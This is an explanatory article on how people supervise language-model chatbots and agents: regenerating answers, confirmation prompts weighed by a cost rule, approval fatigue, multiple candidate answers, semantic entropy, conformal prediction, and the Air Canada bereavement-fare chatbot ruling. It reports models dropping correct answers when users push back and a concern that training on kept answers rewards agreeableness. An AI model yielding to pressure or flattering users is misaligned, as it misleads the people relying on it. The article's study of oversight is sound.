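# How people supervise applications built on language models: regenerating, choosing, approving and undoing

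## What it takes to supervise an unreliable model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies build many applications on these models, including chatbots, which answer questions, and agents, in which the model uses tools over several steps to take actions such as clicking, paying and running commands. Both kinds make mistakes, and users are partly responsible for catching them.

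How hard it is to supervise an unreliable model depends on what the application does. In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) compare chatbots with flight booking. A chatbot can simply let the user regenerate an answer, which means asking for a new one to the same request, or pick from several versions. In flight booking, where an error can cost money, Narayanan and Kapoor call adequate supervision "more tricky" because the application must also avoid annoying the user with too many interruptions. They discuss this only briefly, near the end of the post, and propose no solution.

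### Capable is not the same as reliable

The same request can succeed once and fail the next time, partly because of sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce exactly the same output.

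In practice, setting the temperature to zero often does not make a model repeat the same answer. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged on the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company traced the variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

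Neither birthplace is wrong, and this kind of variation is mostly harmless in a chat. It is also part of why regenerating can help. It matters more for an agent, because a near-tie between two calendar dates can lead to different bookings on different runs. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. But removing the randomness would not remove the errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

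Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from reliability. In their usage, a system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but not reliable at it. Their example is an AI travel agent that books holidays to the correct destination nine times in ten. They expected such a product to fail, because people want consumer products to work every time, like ordinary software. The 90% figure is only an illustration.

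Two agents that both average 90% can also fail in very different ways. One might get every direct flight right and every trip with a stopover wrong, while another fails on one request in ten with no pattern. The first is much easier to supervise, because the user can learn to check trips with stopovers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times, taking the success rate s on that task, computing (2s − 1)² and averaging the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, since each of its tasks always succeeds or always fails. The second agent's score approaches 0.64 as the number of runs per task grows.

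They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general web and file tasks and on simulated customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Newer models broke rules markedly less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The evidence is fairly narrow, with one agent set-up per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks in the customer-service set. Narayanan and Kapoor belong to the group that produced the study, so it is not an independent check on their earlier argument.

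Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable as an autonomous system, so its usefulness depends heavily on that review.

### Noticing, locating, correcting, and doing it in time

Suppose an agent books a flight for 3 May when the user meant 3 June, and then reserves a hotel to match. The user first has to notice the wrong date on a summary page full of fares, baggage rules and seat numbers, where it looks just like a correct one. Then the user has to find the cause, which may be the wording of the request, the agent's reading of it, or a single click twenty steps back. Correcting the error means changing both the flight and the hotel. The user has to do all this before the payment goes through, or at least while the airline still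 gives refunds.

Regeneration spares a chatbot user most of this work. Users can ask for another answer without finding the sentence where the first one went wrong, and they have no deadline until they act on what the answer claims. They still have to notice the error, though, because someone who believes the first answer has no reason to regenerate it. A fluent false statement is no easier to spot in a chat window than a wrong month on a booking page.

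In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed a similar sequence in eight people who supervised agents on five tasks, among them planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants read through the agent's history from the beginning, found the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. An earlier check would have left less to redo, but the agents that the researchers reviewed seldom helped users decide when to check. Some could pause, but only when they were stuck, for instance because they needed a password or card details, and not to have the user check the work so far. Users who didn't watch constantly tended to miss the point at which stepping in would have taken little effort.

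### When an interruption is worth it

The obvious remedy is to make the agent stop and ask, but people use agents so that they won't be asked. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a way to weigh these concerns in interfaces where both the person and the program can start an action. His test case was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook. It read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with a draft appointment.

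Horvitz's principle was to take the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is its value if the user wants the service, multiplied by the probability that the user does, plus its value if the user does not, multiplied by the remaining probability. Suppose, for illustration, that opening the calendar is worth 1 to a user who wants it and 0 to one who does not, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8, and asking is worth 0.85 and 0.6. Asking is then best when the probability that the user wants the calendar is between about 31% and 80%. Below that range the program should do nothing, and above it the program should open the calendar. The range changes with circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone deep in other work, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

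An agent about to buy a ticket has a narrower choice. It can buy now, or it can pause for a confirmation, in which the user must approve the action before it happens. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes through
- d, the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong actions that a reviewer notices and stops
- c, the cost of the interruption to the user

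Horvitz has no separate term for the catch rate; in his scheme the utility of asking absorbs whatever follows the question. Separating it out is useful because so much turns on it. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the errors that slip past the reviewer leave an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L, and the question itself adds c. Asking pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

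**p × d × L > c**

The flight example uses p = 0.1, L = $400 and c = $0.50. These three numbers and the two catch rates in the table are invented.

| | No question | Asking, d = 0.2 | Asking, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from errors | $40.00 | $32.00 | $8.00 |
| Cost of the question | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $40.00 | $32.50 | $8.50 |
| Chance that a booking which goes ahead is wrong | 10% | 8.2% | 2.2% |

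Asking the question is worth fifty cents in both cases. With these numbers, it would be worth it at any catch rate above 1.25%, so even a nearly useless reviewer passes the test. This is a real limitation of the rule, which determines only whether a question is worth asking. After an inattentive user clicks "approve", the booking still has an 8.2% chance of being wrong, barely below the initial 10%.

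The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to fix a caught error and the good bookings that reviewers sometimes reject. Both make asking for approval less attractive.

The next example is a chat answer, again with invented numbers but measured in seconds. Three answers in ten are poor, and regenerating a poor one takes the user five seconds. Even a reviewer who caught every poor answer would save only 1.5 seconds per request on average, and reading a "Shall I show this answer?" pop-up takes longer than that. The application should show the answer without asking, because the user was going to read it anyway and checking it takes almost no extra effort. This holds only while the loss stays at five seconds. If the answer is a drug dose and the reader acts on it, L is at least as large as it was for the flight, and may be much larger.

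L depends heavily on reversibility, which is how fully, how easily and for how long someone can undo an action. If the airline refunds the whole fare for a day after booking, a user who spots a wrong booking within that day loses a few minutes, while one who spots it later loses $400.

The application also needs an estimate of p, which it could take from the agent's stated confidence. At a catch rate of 0.8, the flight rule would let the agent skip the question only if the chance of error were below about 0.16%, so even slight overconfidence matters. Rabanser and colleagues found that stated confidence has come noticeably closer to actual success rates in recent models. On the general tasks, though, it had not become noticeably better at separating successful runs from failed ones, which is what deciding when to ask requires.

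### The price of a question, and what happens to attention

Decision theorists call the benefit of asking a question the "value of information", an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. The agent lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and simulates the replies to a question it might ask. It then computes how much better its final choice would be on average after hearing the reply, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In one test, the agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across this and three other kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative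 in 18 of 20 conditions.

These questions are about what the user wants, which the user knows best. To answer a confirmation, the user must judge whether the agent has got something right, and may not know without looking closely. The same rule therefore applies to confirmations, but it must also account for how often users catch the agent's mistakes.

Assuming that every question takes the same effort to answer is also a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores each question's effort as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. For example, an agent does not need to ask a customer to confirm their only order, but only the customer can approve a replacement product. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and when they saw a difference, they judged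 the higher-scoring conversation more effortful 75% of the time. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per customer-service task cut the total effort score by 36 to 73% and kept 86 to 94% of the task reward. The customers were simulated and do not get tired, so these reductions apply to c but not to d.

With real people, d can change. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lower the catch rate even on the first question. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the EU AI Act's text on human oversight, describes this bias as "automatically relying or over-relying" on what a system produces. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval requests as they become frequent and routine, lowers the catch rate as questions accumulate.

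A last invented example shows why this upsets the rule. The agent takes nine minor steps before it pays for the $400 flight, and each step has a 10% chance of an error that would cost $10. At a catch rate of 0.8, asking about any one of these steps costs $0.50 and saves an expected $0.80, so each question passes the test. If the agent asks only about the payment, the expected total cost of errors and interruptions is $17.50. Asking at all ten points should reduce it to $14.80. But if ten prompts wear the user down to a catch rate of 0.2, the total is $44.20, compared with $49 for never asking. Most of the increase comes from the payment, where the expected loss is $24 higher than at a catch rate of 0.8.

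## Regenerating an answer in a chatbot

A regenerate button never interrupts anyone, so it causes no approval fatigue, but it helps only users who already doubt the answer they have.

### What the button does

Pressing regenerate sends the conversation to the model again, without the rejected answer, and the model randomly samples a new one. The model receives no new information, not even that the user was dissatisfied, so the new answer is not a correction, and on any given question it is as likely to be right as the old one was.

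When a user regenerates an answer, the application can keep both answers or discard the first. The documentation for ChatJS, a toolkit for building chat applications, describes one way to keep both. Each message stores the identifier of the message before it, called its "parent". A regenerated answer has the same parent as the original, so the conversation becomes a tree that branches at that point. The screen shows one branch at a time, with arrows for switching between answers and a counter such as "2/3". Switching back to an older answer also restores the messages that followed it.

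ChatGPT long worked like this, but its handling of old answers became less clear in 2026. According to OpenAI's help article *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users can retry any response or continue from an earlier one in a separate chat. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* dates the separate-chat option to September 2025. On 21 August 2026, users in the forum thread *Urgent regression* (2026) reported that the arrows leading to their earlier answers vanished when they reloaded the page. According to another thread, *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, a "version history" had replaced the arrows, opening an older answer now meant starting a new chat, and temporary chats had lost the feature.

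These complaints come from people the change annoyed, and they don't show how many accounts it affected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* list no change to the arrows between 10 August and 10 September. They do list a change on 21 August that makes long conversations load in sections, which may or may not be related. A later version of the help article, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, leaves out the instructions for retrying, but the button may still be there.

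Guideflow's *How to retry a response in a chat in Claude.ai* shows that Anthropic's Claude has a "Retry" button with a "With no changes" option. Artificial Ideas (2026), a guide that Claude drafted, reports that Claude keeps the old version of a conversation when the user edits a question, while Google's Gemini overwrites it. This may not hold for regenerated answers. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot chat* (2025) announced a response history that let programmers switch between responses and compare them.

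Whether the old answer survives matters because users sometimes prefer it. If the application has overwritten it, pressing the button is a small gamble.

### Asking "are you sure?"

Instead of pressing the regenerate button, a user can type "are you sure?", which changes the input. The model then computes its reply from the question, its first answer and the user's doubt, and that doubt can lead it to abandon a correct answer.

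Regenerating an answer is easy to confuse with asking for another one in a new message. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user, ZhurinovBeket, complained that a new answer made the previous one disappear for good. Someone suggested in reply typing "regenerate" as an ordinary message. This keeps the earlier answer on the screen, but also in the model's input, so the next answer is no longer generated independently of it.

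In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate, by an average of 17%.

Challenging a model's answer can lower accuracy even if the model is equally likely to change a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and, when challenged, changes one answer in five regardless of whether it was right. Changing right answers lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and changing wrong ones raises it by at most 8.

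Pushback that contains information has a different effect. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues argued against models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. But many of the rebuttals supplied the correct answer, which a user with a vague suspicion can't do. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026.

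People who are unhappy with an answer can也 rephrase the question, supply context or start again instead of regenerating it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, describes these as ways of repairing a conversation. Supplying context can raise the chance of a right answer because it gives the model information it lacked, whereas regenerating only adds another attempt with the same chance.

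### How much another draw can add

Suppose each draw is right with probability p, and the draws are independent, so that one has no effect on the next. The chance that all k draws are wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each answer is independently right with probability 0.6, the original answer and two regenerations include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Regenerating twice therefore seems to turn a mediocre chatbot into a good one.

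But p is rarely the same for every question. A chatbot that averages 60% might have a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The chance that at least one of three draws is right is 99.9% on the easy half and 65.7% on the hard half, an average of 82.8%. In the worst case, the chatbot always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, so regenerating doesn't help.

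| Questions (average p = 0.6 in each row) | 1 draw | 3 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 on every question | 60% | 93.6% | 99.99% |
| p = 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 60% | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Always right on 60%, always wrong on 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The table still overstates the benefit of regenerating, because people tend to regenerate after a bad answer, and bad answers come mostly from hard questions. In the second row, a question whose first answer is wrong has a seven in eight chance of belonging to the hard half. The next answer is then right with probability 0.375, well below the chatbot's average of 0.6. After two wrong answers, the probability drops to about 0.31. Someone who has already regenerated twice would usually do better to rewrite the question or look the answer up.

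Research on repeated sampling found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the chance of failing a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a set of problems improves much more slowly because the set includes a few problems that the model almost never solves.

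The formula also assumes that every draw comes from the same model, which isn't always true of a commercial chatbot. OpenAI warns that answers may differ when users continue old chats, because those chats now run on newer models. Regenerating an answer from last year may therefore be a first draw from a different model, with a different p.

### Finding the right answer among the draws

All the percentages in the table measure what researchers call coverage, which is how often at least one of the answers drawn is right. High coverage is only useful to a user who can recognise a right answer. A user who can't will end up with a right answer 60% of the time, however often they regenerate and whether they keep the first answer, the last one or one chosen at random.

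Most users fall somewhere in between. Take a user who accepts every right answer, catches wrong ones at a rate d, and keeps regenerating until an answer seems acceptable. The accepted answer is right with probability:

**p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))**

With p at 0.6, a catch rate d of 0.5 gives 75% and a catch rate of 0.8 gives 88%. On a hard question, where p is 0.3, a catch rate of 0.5 gives only 46%. All of the improvement over p comes from the user's judgement, since the formula reduces to p when d is zero.

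Regenerating several times and trusting the most common answer helps when the model is right more often than not. Suppose each question has only one plausible wrong answer. If p is 0.6 for every question, the majority of three draws is right 64.8% of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard questions, the figure is 59.4%, slightly worse than a single draw. As the number of draws grows, the wrong answer gets the majority almost every time on the hard half, so accuracy falls towards 50% while coverage rises towards 100%.

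Experiments with many more draws show a similar gap. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model from DeepSeek attempt a set of real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a repair as solved if any attempt worked. This improvement is usable for programs because software can run each candidate against automatic tests and keep one that passes.

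The experiments also included mathematical word problems, which had no comparable way to identify a correct answer. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the draws, rose above 95% with 10,000 draws. Majority voting and models trained to score answers stopped improving after several hundred draws, and often failed to select a correct answer when there was one.

Even passing tests does not guarantee that an answer is correct. In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, Narayanan and Kapoor described repeated attempts as a good way to raise the chance of success, and expected cheaper models to become more accurate as a result. Later that year, they and Benedikt Stroebl described a limit to this approach in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). Some wrong programs pass incomplete tests, and generating more candidates does not make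 a passing program any less likely to be wrong, so more computing cannot raise accuracy past a certain point.

Better selection can recover part of the loss. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined many imperfect scoring models, giving more weight to the reliable ones. When they used this method to choose among an open model's answers, it averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about level with o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model of the time. A person asking a chatbot whether an airline gives refunds doesn't have these scoring models and can rely only on their own judgement and whatever they are willing to look up.

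### Regenerating until satisfied

This hardly matters for a birthday poem, because the user's taste is the proper test. Someone who presses the button six times and likes the sixth poem has found a good one.

For a factual question, satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because people more readily accept what they already believe. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the user presses regenerate until the chatbot gives the one they expected. As long as the chatbot sometimes gives each answer, the user will eventually see the expected one and end up no more accurate than before. If half of such users started out right, half finish right, even if the chatbot's first answer would have been right 60% of the time. Those who started out wrong also become more confident, because the chatbot gave the answer they expected.

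Public data on how often people regenerate answers, and which version they keep, are scarce. One person in *Urgent regression* wrote that they always regenerate several times "to make sure and choose the appropriate answer". That shows the habit exists, but not whether the choice improves accuracy. *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision*, a blog post, argues that the button gets people used to treating the first answer as disposable and assuming the next will be better. The post gives figures for how often people press the button but cites no source. The argument is plausible without them, particularly where the new answer overwrites the old one and so looks like an improved version.

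The post adds that a company may reward answers for being agreeable if it trains its model on the assumption that the answer a user kept was better than the one they discarded. The user might have rejected the first answer because it was wrong or because it was unwelcome, and the record looks the same in both cases. As one remedy, the post suggests asking users who press the regenerate button what they wanted to change, with options such as "too long" and "factually off". This would give the model new information, but it would help with factual errors only if the user had noticed them.

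### A wrong answer about a fare

Jake Moffatt had no obvious reason to ask Air Canada's chatbot for a second answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the exchange. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket date.

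This was wrong, because Air Canada did not give bereavement fares for travel already completed. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating this rule. Lerners, a law firm, writes that Moffatt did not read the linked page, though this isn't in the decision itself.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for C$794.98 and a return ticket five days later for C$845.38. On the first day, Moffatt also phoned the airline, asked a person about the size of the discount, and learned that each bereavement fare would be about C$380. The chatbot's error was about when to claim the discount, and there is no evidence that the call covered applying after the trip.

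Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the following months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

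He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this amounted to negligent misrepresentation. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Despite his careful review, the decision contains an arithmetic error. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36, so he wrongly corrected Moffatt's subtraction and set the damages $10 too low.

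Business Law Today notes that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision. The chatbot also may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot returned a prewritten reply, asking again would have produced the same words.

A modern chatbot with a regenerate button might have given Moffatt a different answer on the second attempt, but only if Moffatt had pressed the button. The first reply was clear and specific, and it came from the company that sold the tickets. In the formula, Moffatt's catch rate for this error was zero, so the number of available draws made no difference. If Moffatt had pressed the button out of caution and seen two contradictory answers, the next step would have been to open the policy page, which was one click away from the first answer.

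The error became apparent only when Air Canada refused the refund, after Moffatt had paid for both flights. The tribunal did not order the airline to cover the cost of the error until February 2024, fifteen months after the purchase.

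## Showing several answers at once

An application can generate several outputs for the same request, called candidates, and show them together. This lets users see when the candidates contradict each other, even if they had no reason to press regenerate. Google's Bard chatbot could show three responses this way, as Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) mention in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*.

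### Contradictory answers about Nobel prizes

The central experiment on this is *One vs. Many* (2024), by Lee, Son and colleagues. They first looked at how a chatbot's answers differ. In September 2023 they put 20 questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets common misconceptions. They asked each question twice, then either rephrased it or asked whether the answer was correct. Comparing the replies in 60 pairs, they found five types of inconsistency:

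- **Main answer:** the replies reach different conclusions and support them with different details.
- **Detail volume:** the conclusion is the same, but one reply has more supporting details.
- **Detail content:** the conclusion and the number of details are the same, but the details differ.
- **Detail expansion:** the conclusion and details are the same, but one reply explains some of the details further.
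- **Paraphrasing:** only the wording differs.

Paraphrasing was the most common type. Lee and colleagues expected contradictory main answers to affect readers most, so they built the experiment around those.

They asked GPT-3.5 which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science until they had one passage that named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and another that named Germany. They edited both by hand to at most 180 words and used ChatGPT to paraphrase them. Each of 252 people in the US and UK then read one, two or three passages. Eighteen people read each of the 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages.

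Participants guessed the answer before reading. After reading, they rated the AI's capability on a seven-point scale and answered three comprehension questions without looking anything up. The questions covered the main answer, a detail that varied with it, and a detail that was the same in every passage.

Contradictions lowered the capability rating by about 0.16 standard deviations overall, 0.18 for people with two passages and 0.13 for people with three. Average comprehension was similar whether or not the passages agreed. But in a regression that adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were right and which came first, contradictions raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations overall and by 0.11 with two passages, with no significant effect with three. The gain was largest for the main answer and absent for the detail that never varied.

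That adjustment is questionable. Passages contradict each other exactly when some are right and some are wrong, and the regression also includes variables for the share that were right, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of reading a partly correct set. People also scored higher when more of their passages were correct, so the comprehension score partly reflects the accuracy of the passages they were given.

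Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level, two passages improved comprehension and three reduced it, although the average scores were close. The advantage of two passages grew with the simulated model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues still recommend a single answer for models that are right more than 90% of the time, because extra answers would rarely expose an error and might introduce one. They recommend two for weaker models.

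### A warning that doesn't point at the error

Lee and colleagues also recorded how many people switched to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. When the passages disagreed, the majority answer counted as the AI's. The table combines the experiment's groups.

| First guess | Passages | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |
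| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Right | Two wrong, one right | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When all the passages agreed, or there was only one, nearly everyone switched, including people who had started out right. A dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, a contradiction makes readers more cautious without helping them tell which passage to distrust. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed.

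*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered 2026 experiment, split an AI's advice into separate parts and found a similar pattern. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The AI was right on 75% of trials, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

General caution is useful if the model's answers contradict each other mainly when the model is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, this caution leads people to reject good answers as often as bad ones. Lee and colleagues chose the mix of passages themselves, so their experiment can't show how often real contradictions occur alongside errors.

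### More advisers and unanimous mistakes

In a later experiment, Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. They found no significant difference in trust, workload or how human the model seemed, though a study this small could easily have missed one.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of tests, and each was right in exactly 70% of cases. The language model GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

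Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. There was no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. In the dating task, the typical participant with three advisers would still have done slightly better by picking any one adviser and copying it every time.

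Participants who began with the right answer usually abandoned it when all three advisers gave the wrong one. They kept it 21% of the time on questions about incomes, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one adviser agreed with them, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. But a dissenting adviser also made people less likely to accept a correct majority. On incomes, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46% when they were split.

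These advisers came from different random samples of the data, so their agreement was some evidence that they were right. Several answers from one chatbot come from the same training, so they can all make the same mistake. Swoopes and colleagues gave some participants a puzzle asking whether Clarissa or Keira has an elder brother. Clarissa has a brother and is the youngest in her family, while Keira is the oldest in hers. Eight of the ten GPT-4 answers in one display began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother, so a majority vote on the opening sentences would have been wrong. Some of the eight contradicted themselves a sentence or two later.

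The participants who saw differing answers to the puzzle had a reason to doubt them. But someone who had received consistent answers to a question about Jupiter said that if the main answer stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Showing ten answers could therefore be worse than showing one when the model makes the same error every time, because the repetition looks like confirmation.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

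Software can compare the answers itself and bother the user only when they disagree. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which comes from work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes an implementation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Draw several answers to the same prompt from the same model. This study drew 25.
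2. Use a smaller language model to judge whether one answer follows from another. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Find the share of answers in each group (p₁, p₂ and so on) and compute the entropy.

**H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)**

H is zero when every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. The application can flag a question when H exceeds a limit the developer has chosen. For long answers, the study checked one claim at a time, grouping the samples by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

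Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways. A measure based on wording would count "one bag is free" and "you can check a bag at no charge" as a disagreement.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) credits the method with strong detection across tasks, but *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. BEACON's method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, reached 0.825 in its best run. The comparison uses BEACON's own benchmark, so it isn't a neutral test.

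Results should also depend on what kind of errors a model makes. Semantic entropy detects confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change from one sample to the next. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), these are only some of a model's false statements. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as one where the model's default answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. The semantic entropy of such an error is zero, the same as for a correct answer that the model always gives.

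An invented example shows how much this can limit the method. Suppose a model always answers 70% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to another 10%. On the remaining 20%, each draw is equally likely to be the right answer or one particular wrong answer. A single answer is then wrong 20% of the time. If the application draws five answers and flags every question on which they differ, it flags about 19% of questions and catches 47% of the errors. Of the answers it doesn't flag, 13% are still wrong. Drawing more answers could not reduce that below 12.5%, because the repeated mistakes never trigger a flag.

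Drawing five answers also takes roughly five times as much computing as drawing one. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues developed a version that needs less computing, which estimates the entropy with small "probes" instead of drawing several answers.

### A set that should contain the right answer

Conformal prediction builds a set of answers that has a stated probability of containing an acceptable one. It is simplest for multiple-choice questions. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) tested it on such questions with language models and a target probability of 95%.

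The developer first has to calibrate the system, which means using questions with known answers to decide how inclusive the sets should be. With 99 such questions, the steps are:

1. Run the model on each question and record the probability it gives to the correct option.
2. Sort the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 95th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.12.
3. For each new question, show every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.12.

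If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model gives its correct option is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the top 95, in which case the set includes the correct option. The 95% chance holds even if the model is poor or overconfident. A worse model produces larger sets, and a set that contains every option always includes the correct one but doesn't help the user choose.

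The 95% is an average over all questions. If four questions in five are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, the guarantee still holds when the sets for the hard questions contain it only 79% of the time. The guarantee fails if the new questions differ from the calibration questions, for instance because an airline has since changed its baggage rules.

Free-text answers add a further difficulty because there is no fixed list of options. The application must choose from answers that the model has generated, and all of them may be wrong. In that case, the developer might have to generate more answers, accept a lower guarantee or let the application decline to answer. Someone also has to decide which answers to the calibration questions count as acceptable.

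A set of answers can include the right one without showing the user which it is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its answers are more credible, so it's hard to predict how even a rational person would use it. If a set contains two answers and has a 95% chance of including the right one, a user who picks at random is right only 47.5% of the time.

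Zhang and colleagues had people label images with the help of such sets, but a set of image labels is much quicker to read than a set of paragraphs. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment is closer to comparing written answers, although its panels of advisers had no coverage guarantee. Reading the advice of five advisers made participants significantly more accurate in all three tasks when the advisers split four to one, but there was no significant improvement in any task when they split three to two. People shown a small set of plausible answers may be in much the same position as those shown the three-to-two split.

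### Five answers about a suitcase

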